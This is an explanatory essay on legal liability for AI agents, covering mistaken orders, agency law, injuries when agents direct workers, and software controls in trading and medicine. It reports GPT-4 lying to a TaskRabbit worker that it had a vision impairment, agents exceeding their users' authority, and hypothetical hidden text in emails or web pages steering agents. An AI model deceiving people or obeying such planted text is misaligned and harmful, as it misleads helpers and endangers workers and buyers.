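Suppose the warehouse tells its agent to buy ten pallets of film at €400 each, and the agent orders and pays for 100. The bill is €40,000 instead of €4,000. A €5,000 spending cap would have blocked the order. The bank is unlikely to help, because the warehouse gave the agent access to the account and the bank carried out the instruction it received. Who bears the loss therefore depends mainly on the contract with the seller.

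| What went wrong | Is the warehouse bound to the seller? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent erred, and the seller could not have known | Usually yes | The warehouse |
| The seller's page misled the agent | Probably not for the extra 90 pallets | The seller |
| The agent misread the instruction, and the order looked odd | Depends on what the seller should have noticed | The seller, or the warehouse with a limited claim against the agent's supplier |

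In the first case, the order is the warehouse's first, and 100 pallets is a normal quantity for the seller's customers. American courts usually enforce a contract against a party that made a mistake on its own, unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement would be unconscionable. Article 8 would not help the warehouse either, because the seller had no sign that anything was wrong.

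The warehouse can still reduce its loss by refusing the extra film early. A seller that keeps the goods can normally claim only what it loses, not their full price. If it can resell the 90 pallets for €340 each, it loses €60 on each, or €5,400 in total, plus its costs.

Cancelling may be easier under German law. A party that declares something it did not mean can cancel the contract, but must compensate the other side for relying on it. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online retailer cancel the sale of a laptop worth about €2,650 because a data transfer fault had changed the advertised price to €245. The warehouse could argue that its software garbled a correct number in the same way. The seller would answer that an agent makes some decisions itself as well as transmitting its owner's, and that bad judgement is no ground for cancelling. The argument for cancelling is stronger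 if the owner specified the quantity than if she told the agent to buy whatever the warehouse needed.

In the second case, the seller's order form has a box marked "pallets" that counts bundles of ten pallets. The agent enters 10 and receives 100. The seller caused the mistake, which American law recognises as a ground for cancelling the contract, and *Moffatt* supports holding a business to the statements on its website. The seller might object that a human buyer would have noticed the total of €40,000. That objection has some force if the total was prominent, but it is harder to accept from a seller whose website invites orders from software. If the seller had placed hidden text on the page to make agents buy more, it would have committed fraud.

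In the third case, the agent misread a clear instruction. The reason for the error makes little difference between the warehouse and the seller, because the warehouse chose the agent. Whether the seller should have noticed the error matters much more. If the warehouse had bought exactly ten pallets every month for three years, a sales clerk would probably have called to check the order. Under Article 8, a seller that replaces the clerk with a program may lose the sale if the program fails to flag the unusual quantity. A mandate for ten pallets attached to the order would be even stronger evidence that the seller should have noticed.

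If the contract stands, the warehouse can seek compensation from the agent's supplier, and a log showing "10" in the instruction and "100" in the order would support its claim. But suppliers usually cap their liability at about a year's fees, so a warehouse that pays €3,000 a year might recover only €3,000 of its €5,400 loss.

A household would have more protection from the seller. In the EU, consumers can return many goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so most arguments about mistake are unnecessary. The European Law Institute (ELI) has also proposed model rules for agents that shop for consumers, which it calls digital assistants. The rules, which are not law, were adopted on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025) and cover both the supply of the assistant and the contracts it makes (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar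 II*, 2025).

### Can software hold authority?

Agency law is an older set of rules for people who buy on someone else's behalf. A principal authorises an agent to act for it, and the agent's acts bind the principal. Authority is actual if the principal gave it, and apparent if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has it.

Many lawyers would apply the same reasoning to software. If the warehouse had given its purchasing agent a trade account with €50,000 of credit and had paid for the agent's orders for months, the seller could reasonably assume that the agent had authority to order 100 pallets, even though it had been told to order ten. An order for 10,000 pallets would not bind the warehouse. This approach protects sellers who behave sensibly, and courts already know how to use it.

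One objection to applying agency law is that agency is a relationship between two persons, and a program can't consent to act for anyone. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense. A human buyer who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the seller for claiming powers he lacked, and his employer for disobeying instructions, but a software agent has no assets and can't be sued. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, adds that principals aren't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law stops being useful where the speed and autonomy of AI cause the most trouble.

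The objection is right about the doctrine but changes fewer results than it seems to. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, and the American statute treats them in much the same way. A user is bound by what a tool does, so the question of the tool's authority doesn't arise. That closes Chesterman's gap for the seller, but it could be too harsh on the user billed for 10,000 pallets. Something like apparent authority is still needed to decide which orders a seller can reasonably take at face value, and Article 8 provides it without treating software as capable of consent.

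Agency law can also guide how developers design agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a specification of harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority or misleading outsiders about it, and argues against applying it directly. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (2026), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose "traffic light" rules that vary an agent's authorisation with the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to software. A personal guarantee for a company's debts might belong on such a list.

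*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to give AI agents limited legal personhood, so that they could make contracts and bear responsibility for their own conduct. That would help the film seller only if the agent had money or insurance. Otherwise the warehouse could keep the benefit of good purchases and leave the debts from bad ones with a program that owns nothing, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

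Legal personhood for agents looks more attractive when there is no owner to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "orphan AI agent" for an agent whose deployer has died, dissolved, hidden its identity or never existed as a legal person. Attributing the agent's actions to its user doesn't help when nobody can find the user. The paper proposes a registration system in which an agent could trade only if it had a digital link to a recognised person or company. A film seller could then check the link before accepting an order. A registered company could still dissolve after ordering, so a seller dealing with an unfamiliar agent would still be wise to ask for payment first.

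## Who answers for harm when an agent gets a person to act?

An agent can pay an invoice by itself, but it needs a person to move a pallet. The purchasing agent contributed to an injury this way when its message led a worker to walk into the aisle beside the robot arm. Courts then have to decide how to divide responsibility between the person who acted and the companies behind the message.

### Employees, strangers and people who ask for advice

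An agent can most easily direct its owner's employees, who often receive instructions by message and may face discipline for ignoring them. But software with no authority over anyone can also lead to physical harm. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw the conversation, so it is unclear exactly what ChatGPT advised.

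An agent with money can also hire strangers. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched for this purpose on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), an agent can search for workers by skill, location and rate through an API and book one. The site holds the payment until the worker finishes.

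The site's own figures make it look busier than it is. It claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). On 20 February its homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", or paid tasks, but only 303 listings were public. The numbers apparently differ because one listing can seek many workers.

The best data come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which covers 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 labelled the requester as "human", 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Just under half of the listings required physical action, and more than half were already marked "cancelled".

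Users or the platform assign these labels, and nobody can verify them from public data. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". One person in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", although a human artist had arranged it. Another earned €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Although RentAHuman is good evidence that an agent can hire a stranger, it is weak evidence that many agents do so.

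### When a person's choice breaks the chain

Lawyers speak of a chain of causation between a wrongful act and the harm. If someone else's later act breaks the chain, the first person is no longer responsible for what follows. In the English case *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the first man's manslaughter conviction because the man who died was an adult who had made a free and informed choice.

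The argument that the chain of causation has broken is much weaker against the worker in the aisle than against a chatbot user who reads a clear warning and goes ahead anyway. The worker was doing his job when he obeyed a message from his employer's system, and the message didn't warn him about the arm.

Civil courts tend to be less willing to find that another person's act breaks the chain of causation, because they ask mainly what the defendant should have foreseen. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another person's act doesn't excuse the defendant if the defendant was negligent because that act was likely. A company that sets up an agent to give instructions would struggle to argue that it didn't expect people to follow them.

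Even reckless behaviour can be foreseeable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a California case in which a radio station encouraged teenagers to chase a travelling disc jockey. Two of them caused a fatal crash while speeding after him, and California's Supreme Court held the station liable. The state court limited its ruling to "a competitive scramble", but an agent that promised a bonus to the first courier to arrive could create much the same danger.

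Developers may still argue that an injury was unforeseeable because the events leading to it were new or obscure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defense would misplace responsibility. This is convincing for an agent that directs warehouse work, since a developer doesn't need to predict the exact message to know that a bad one could hurt somebody. It is less convincing for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, because any large library could also contain something that leads to an injury.

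### The unwitting helper

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper is as guilty as if she had committed it herself. The "agent" in this doctrine is a human being. In an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the mother's baby. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave it to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder.

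The doctrine works well if a criminal is behind the message. Suppose an attacker hides text in a supplier's email so that the purchasing agent sends a worker towards a running machine. The attacker means to hurt the worker, and neither the worker nor the software understands the plan. A prosecutor could treat both as the attacker's instruments.

It doesn't work if the agent produces the dangerous instruction without anyone intending harm. The worker is innocent, the program can't legally have a guilty mind, and the owner only wanted cheaper film.

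An agent can deceive the person helping it without being told to. In a test OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers had helped it with the task but had not told it to lie.

An agent could also divide a job among strangers. One might buy a chemical, another deliver it and a third pour it into a tank, each knowing only a harmless part of the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, warns that marketplaces' filters must recognise dangerous combinations of harmless-looking steps. It treats liability for an agent's unlawful or dangerous instructions as an open research question.

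### Judging conduct instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a way to assign liability even though an AI program has no guilty mind. They see AI programs as technologies that people use, not as responsible actors, but worry that laws based on intention could let those people escape liability.

Their first suggestion is to presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to judge the people and companies behind it by an objective standard, based on what reasonable care requires rather than what they actually thought. Negligence law already works this way. After the accident in the aisle, a court would ask whether a reasonable warehouse would have let the agent direct the night shift while the fence was open, and whether a reasonable supplier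 would have tested for such messages.

Ayres and Balkin add that a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with software. If the warehouse would have been liable for a message from a shift manager, it should be liable for the same message from the agent. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because courts can make a familiar comparison without needing a theory of what a language model intends.

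They argue that the law requires proof of a state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. American prosecutors must show that someone who made threats online understood that the threats could frighten people, partly so that others don't censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect, and it doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution.

That is true of the program, but any punishment falls on a person. The two applications that Ayres and Balkin work out, defamation and copyright, are mostly about money. Convicting a careless programmer of a crime that normally requires intent to kill would be much harsher. Their approach therefore suits compensation better than serious criminal charges.

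*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It relies partly on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies. This approach might help with a law against deceit that would otherwise not cover GPT-4's excuse. In an ordinary injury case, though, a court could settle the dispute by examining what the company did, and the factors would add a second dispute about the agent's behaviour.

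### Is an instruction information or a product?

An injured person who can't prove carelessness will want to rely on strict liability for defective products, but EU law doesn't treat information as a product. The leading case on this point concerns a newspaper column about horseradish.

On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply horseradish poultices for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader kept one on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the *Krone* judgment, explains that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service and the printed paper was only its medium. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

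In *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, Mantrov (2023) notes that the result would have been different if the newspaper's ink had caused the rash. He leaves open whether the court's reasoning extends to goods with digital content, such as cars with navigation systems.

The new Product Liability Directive doesn't settle whether it covers harm caused by an agent's message to a worker. Its preamble, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, gives media files and e-books as examples of the information the Directive excludes, but also says that software can cause damage "through its execution". An agent's message is both information and a result of running software.

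American courts have made a similar distinction. In *Winter*, two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because liability without fault could discourage people from sharing ideas. It also held that publishers have no duty to check their authors' facts.

The mushroom hunters had compared the encyclopedia to aeronautical charts, which several courts treat as products. The Ninth Circuit replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use one. A compass can be defective because it points its user the wrong way, even if the device itself injures no one. The court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might fall into the same category as the compass.

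The California Court of Appeal heard one of the chart cases, *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, in 1985. A jet had hit a hill near Adirondack Airport in New York on a snowy night in 1972, killing everyone on board. The hill was 2,257 feet high, but the chart left it out and showed a nearby hill of 1,991 feet. The plane was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear only the hill on the chart. The chart's publisher blamed the crew for descending below the legal minimum. The court held that such a mistake could be foreseeable, so the mistake might reduce the compensation without ruling it out.

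| Source of the guidance | Error | Who relied on it | Is it a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper column in *Krone* | "Hours" instead of "minutes" | A reader with a sore ankle | No |
| Encyclopedia in *Winter* | Allegedly misleading descriptions of deadly species | Two mushroom hunters | No |
| Approach chart in *Fluor* | The highest hill nearby was missing | The crew of a jet | Yes |
| Purchasing agent's message | No mention of the arm or the open fence | A warehouse worker | Undecided |

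The worker uses the agent's message more like the chart than the encyclopedia. The worker doesn't read it for its ideas, and the concern for free expression in *Winter* has little to do with a note about where to stack film.

The California Court of Appeal quoted with approval an earlier ruling that distinguished mass-produced charts from data that a business tailors to one customer. The agent's supplier could use that distinction, because the agent wrote the message for a particular shift on a particular night. But a tendency to ignore dangers near the places where the agent sends people would affect every customer.

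*Krone* is a bigger obstacle in Europe because it excludes advice about the use of "another physical item", which could describe many warehouse instructions. But the newspaper in that case only printed an outside expert's column, whereas the agent writes its own messages. If the agent is meant to give instructions, a tendency to give dangerous ones is a fault in how it works.

A sensible test would be where the error began. The fault lies in the information if the agent accurately repeats a chemical manufacturer's incorrect safety sheet, and in the software if the agent ignores a correct one. No EU court has yet adopted this test, and it would be harder to apply to a chatbot that had learned a false claim from its training data. Medicine has separate rules for software that advises clinicians.

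### What employers owe staff who take orders from software

Workplace law protects employees more dependably. The EU's Directive 89/391/EEC makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work. They must assess risks and train staff, including when they introduce new technology. They remain responsible even if they bring in outside safety experts, and even though workers have their own duty to take care. The warehouse therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent's supplier should have prevented the message.

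The last of these rules matters because a worker who follows software's instructions is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, deals more directly with management by software. Its preamble lists giving instructions among the managers' functions that automated systems increasingly replace. Article 12 requires digital labour platforms to evaluate the risks their systems create for workers, including accidents, stress and poor ergonomics, and to take preventive measures. Platforms may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. Article 10 requires them to review the effects of automated decisions at least every two years and to have people with the authority to override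 those decisions.

The night shift would benefit from these protections, but the warehouse isn't a digital labour platform, because it doesn't provide customers with a service that organises other people's work. A courier employed by a delivery app therefore has specific rights against dangerous software, while a warehouse employee must rely on the general duty, a difference that is hard to justify when software directs them both.

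Many couriers don't have these rights in practice yet. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and the fourth was apparently Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). In the other countries, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country implements it.

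### Who is the employer when an agent posts the job?

A software agent can't be an employer, because it isn't a legal person. If it hires someone for ten minutes through a website, the worker will usually be self-employed. The worker would then have no rights under the safety rules in Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive, which cover only people in an employment relationship. The directive's rules on transparency and human review can also apply to self-employed people.

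The directive does make it easier to prove employment. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the platform employs the worker unless it proves otherwise. But a website counts as a platform only if it uses automated monitoring or decision-making and organises the work, which includes a significant role in matching workers to tasks. A site that merely displays offers doesn't qualify. RentAHuman also handles bookings and payments, so its status is arguable.

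The European Union's legislators wrote the presumption of employment with a particular kind of platform in mind, one whose own software manages the workers. On a site like RentAHuman, the client's agent may choose the worker, write the instructions and check the result. The client then has most of the control, but the presumption applies only to the platform. A national court could still find that the client is the employer under its ordinary tests, especially if the same person regularly works for that client.

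Self-employed workers can also sue for negligence, and some countries protect them further. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, a business must protect people it doesn't employ from the risks of its activities, as far as is reasonably practicable.

The worker first has to find out who hired him. YeckehZaare found that nearly a third of listings required workers to prove their identity, but the requester labels couldn't show who had designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it.

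### Acid beside the bleach

Suppose the warehouse also stores cleaning products. Film fills the shelves, so the purchasing agent searches the stock records for space and finds that cage 6 is half empty. It messages a worker: "Move pallet 14 to cage 6 before the morning delivery." The pallet holds drums of acidic descaler, and the cage holds bleach. Mixing the two produces chlorine gas. A damaged drum leaks into some spilled bleach, and the worker inhales the gas.

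The worker's act is unlikely to break the chain of causation, because he was following an instruction that didn't mention the danger. If a label on the drum warned against storing it near bleach, he may have been careless, but the warehouse should expect a worker in a hurry to miss a label sometimes. The result would probably be different if he had read the label and mixed the chemicals to hurt a colleague.

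The warehouse company has broken its own duties, even though nobody there wrote the message. Under the EU's Directive 98/24/EC, employers must keep incompatible chemicals apart and assess any new activity involving hazardous chemicals before it begins. Prosecutors could charge the company with a safety offence, which in many countries doesn't require proof of intent.

The worker may still be unable to sue his employer. In many countries, accident insurance pays injured employees without proof of fault, and in exchange they give up most negligence claims against the employer. They can usually still sue other companies, so it matters a lot to him whether the agent's message counts as information or as the result of defective software. The supplier might add that it sold a purchasing tool and never meant it to manage chemicals, but that argument would be weak if its advertising showed the agent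 organising a stockroom.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court could reduce what the supplier of a defective agent owes the worker because of his own carelessness, but not because of the warehouse's. If his losses are €80,000 and the court reduces his claim by a quarter because he ignored the label, the supplier owes him €60,000, even if the warehouse was more to blame than the supplier or the worker.

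A stranger the agent hired online could bring the same product claim. But he would probably have no accident insurance from an employer and no training in handling chemicals, and he would know less than the staff about what was in the cage.

The €5,000 spending cap wouldn't have prevented the accident, because moving a pallet costs nothing. The warehouse needs ordinary code that checks each storage instruction against a list of chemicals that must be kept apart, and blocks any that conflict with it.

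## How did finance and medicine write safety rules for software?

Finance and medicine both have safety rules for software that apply even when there are no moving parts. In stock trading, as in the warehouse, a program can send a valid instruction that nobody wanted, faster than anyone can react. American and European laws already require brokers to check instructions with ordinary code before they reach the market. Medicine has rules for software that only produces information, such as a diagnosis, which can harm patients if someone acts on it.

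### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

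Knight's router split each customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders for different exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked properly.

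In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. Power Peg started and, because it had no working counter, kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

In 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Engineers tried to fix the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

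Before the market opened, an internal system had warned staff in 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. A credential check would not have stopped the orders, because they all came through Knight's own connection.

### The limit that Knight hadn't connected

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with access to an exchange to limit their "financial exposure", so it counts the kind of loss that most product safety laws ignore. The broker's controls must:

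- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems;
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's program trades through the broker's connection, so a customer can't raise its own limit. Every year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

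Knight had controls at earlier stages but too few where orders left the router for the market. No program compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which would have shown 212 orders turning into millions. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to the software that sent the orders. A linked limit would have acted almost at once. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and

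$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second,

so at the average rate Knight would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Instead, the firm relied on employees watching a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. The rule required the right controls but left Knight to judge whether it had them. Knight's staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was different from certifying that its controls complied.

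Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Europe's longer list

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more specific rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must test each algorithm away from the live market, and someone chosen by senior management must approve its release. Software must check the price, value and volume of each order before it goes out. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds.

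One provision closely fits what went wrong at Knight. Firms must have a "throttle" that counts how often a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a set number of runs. The system stays off until a designated employee switches it back on.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders they have sent. The regulation requires them to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that they can cancel orders selectively.

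| Control | SEC rule | EU regulation | Knight in August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed it | Block or cancel orders that threaten the firm's risk limits | A $2 million account limit with no link to order entry |
| Repeated orders | Reject apparent duplicates | Throttle that disables the system | No comparison of outgoing with incoming orders |
| Cancelling open orders | No express duty | Kill function | No clear guidance on when to disconnect |
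| Changes to software | Covered only by the general duty to manage risk | Testing, review and a record of who approved each change | No second person to check the installation |
| Responsibility | The broker, with a yearly certificate from its chief executive | The firm, even for software it bought | A certificate with the wrong wording |

A kill function would have helped Knight only if someone had used it early, because it can't reverse completed trades. Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices, but after Knight's accident they did so in only six stocks.

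The rule on responsibility avoids many of the disputes that arise under product law. A firm that buys a trading algorithm remains fully responsible for meeting the regulation's requirements, so a regulator can act without first deciding whether the developer or the user caused the fault. But the rule doesn't compensate anyone who loses money. The SEC found that Knight's trades gave some other investors worse prices and some better ones, and the investors who lost money would have had to bring their own claims.

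### A $444 billion typing error

The best evidence on whether such controls work comes from a mistake at Citigroup's London subsidiary. On 2 May 2022 a trader wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed that figure into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. This created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

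| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Two limits in the order system blocked part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system blocked seven more orders on arrival | About $7 billion |
| The rest went to an algorithm that would sell it gradually over the day | $189 billion |
| Four further controls suspended 242 of these orders | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled what was left | $1.4 billion |

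Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order but still lost $48 million. Within five minutes, an index of large European companies outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

Citigroup used two kinds of limit. Traders could not override a "hard block" but could dismiss a "soft block", which was only a warning. The order produced 711 messages of both kinds in one window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader dismissed all the soft blocks without realising the mistake. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, criticises the lack of a hard block on an order's total value. Such a block would have stopped all $444 billion, and Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one. The London desk had a hard block for each company's shares, but at $2 billion it was too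 high to help much, and Citigroup later cut it to $250 million.

Human monitoring did even worse. One team was away and had handed its work to another, which didn't act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of its alerts, and the team sent its email about 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

The hard blocks and the gradual selling therefore helped most. The blocks stopped orders, and the gradual selling gave the trader about a quarter of an hour to notice. This supports putting an agent's spending limit in code instead of relying on a manager to approve each order.

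The two British regulators fined the subsidiary a total of £61.6 million, more than the error had cost it. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, had repeatedly criticised its trading controls in the years before the accident. Germany's regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's Frankfurt subsidiary nearly €13 million. The Frankfurt subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its computer trading to London, but BaFin still held it responsible, according to Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error*.

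### What inspectors found, and what they can't show

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it covered, but some had poorly documented tests or hadn't made clear who was in charge of the controls. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed EU firms after the 2022 crash. It found that most had pre-trade controls but that their practices were "not always robust", according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025).

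These reviews show that firms have installed the controls, but not how many accidents the controls have prevented. Estimating that number would require figures on blocked orders, or a comparison with similar firms that had no controls. The Citigroup notices are more informative because they record how much each control stopped, though they describe only one error by a person at a keyboard.

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses the weaknesses that both accidents exposed. A limit that a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. When an algorithm splits an order, the firm should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check that Knight lacked.

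The briefing also notes that the AI Act doesn't currently treat AI-based trading as high-risk. That matters less for trading than for the purchasing agent, because the trading rules apply to any algorithm that sets the terms of an order, whether or not it uses AI. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

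The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) states that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The report warns that agents may exceed their users' authority, and that general-purpose agents may not know enough about specialised work to do it reliably. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, describes a newer edition that also covers agents.

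### Grading software by how ill the patient is

A trading limit can stop an order, but medical software often does harm by giving doctors wrong information, without sending any order. For example, a program might wrongly report that a scan is clear, and a doctor might then send the patient home. In 2013 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defined "software as a medical device" as software that has a medical purpose and achieves it "without being part of a hardware medical device". In 2014 it published a framework that sorts such software into four categories, from I (the lowest) to IV.

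| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software informs a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The columns show how much people rely on the software. In the first, someone acts on its output immediately or soon. In the second, the output guides what happens next, such as which patients need further tests. In the third, the output adds to what a doctor already has to consider. A program that examines brain scans to decide how to treat a stroke is in category IV, while one that lists possible creams for a mild rash is in category I.

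The framework isn't law, but legislators have used similar ideas. The EU's medical device rules, for example, put software in a stricter class if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm.

This approach covers harm that software causes through other people much better than machinery law does. A patient can be at risk from software in another country, because the risk comes from someone relying on the software rather than from being near it. The grid also leaves out how often the software is wrong, so regulators can grade a program before anyone knows its error rate. The disadvantage is that excellent and poor programs with the same purpose get the same grade, and only later testing can distinguish them.

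The grade also depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use may never receive a grade, even if people ask it for medical advice, as the man with bromide poisoning did.

### When the FDA leaves the decision to the doctor

American law exempts some software from device regulation because a professional makes the decision. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

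1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

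The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

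That change is sensible when only one treatment is appropriate, because adding worse options wouldn't make patients safer. But it makes the fourth condition more important. A doctor who sees a single recommendation has less reason to think about alternatives, and one with ten minutes per patient may not read the explanation. If the software uses a language model, its explanation may sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer.

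The purchasing agent sent the worker into the aisle beside the robot arm without any of the protection this exemption depends on. The message included no reasons for him to review, and he had no professional training in judging it.

### A prescriber with a short list

In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state had already let another company's AI renew clinicians' prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Nolla's system goes further by choosing the treatment itself.

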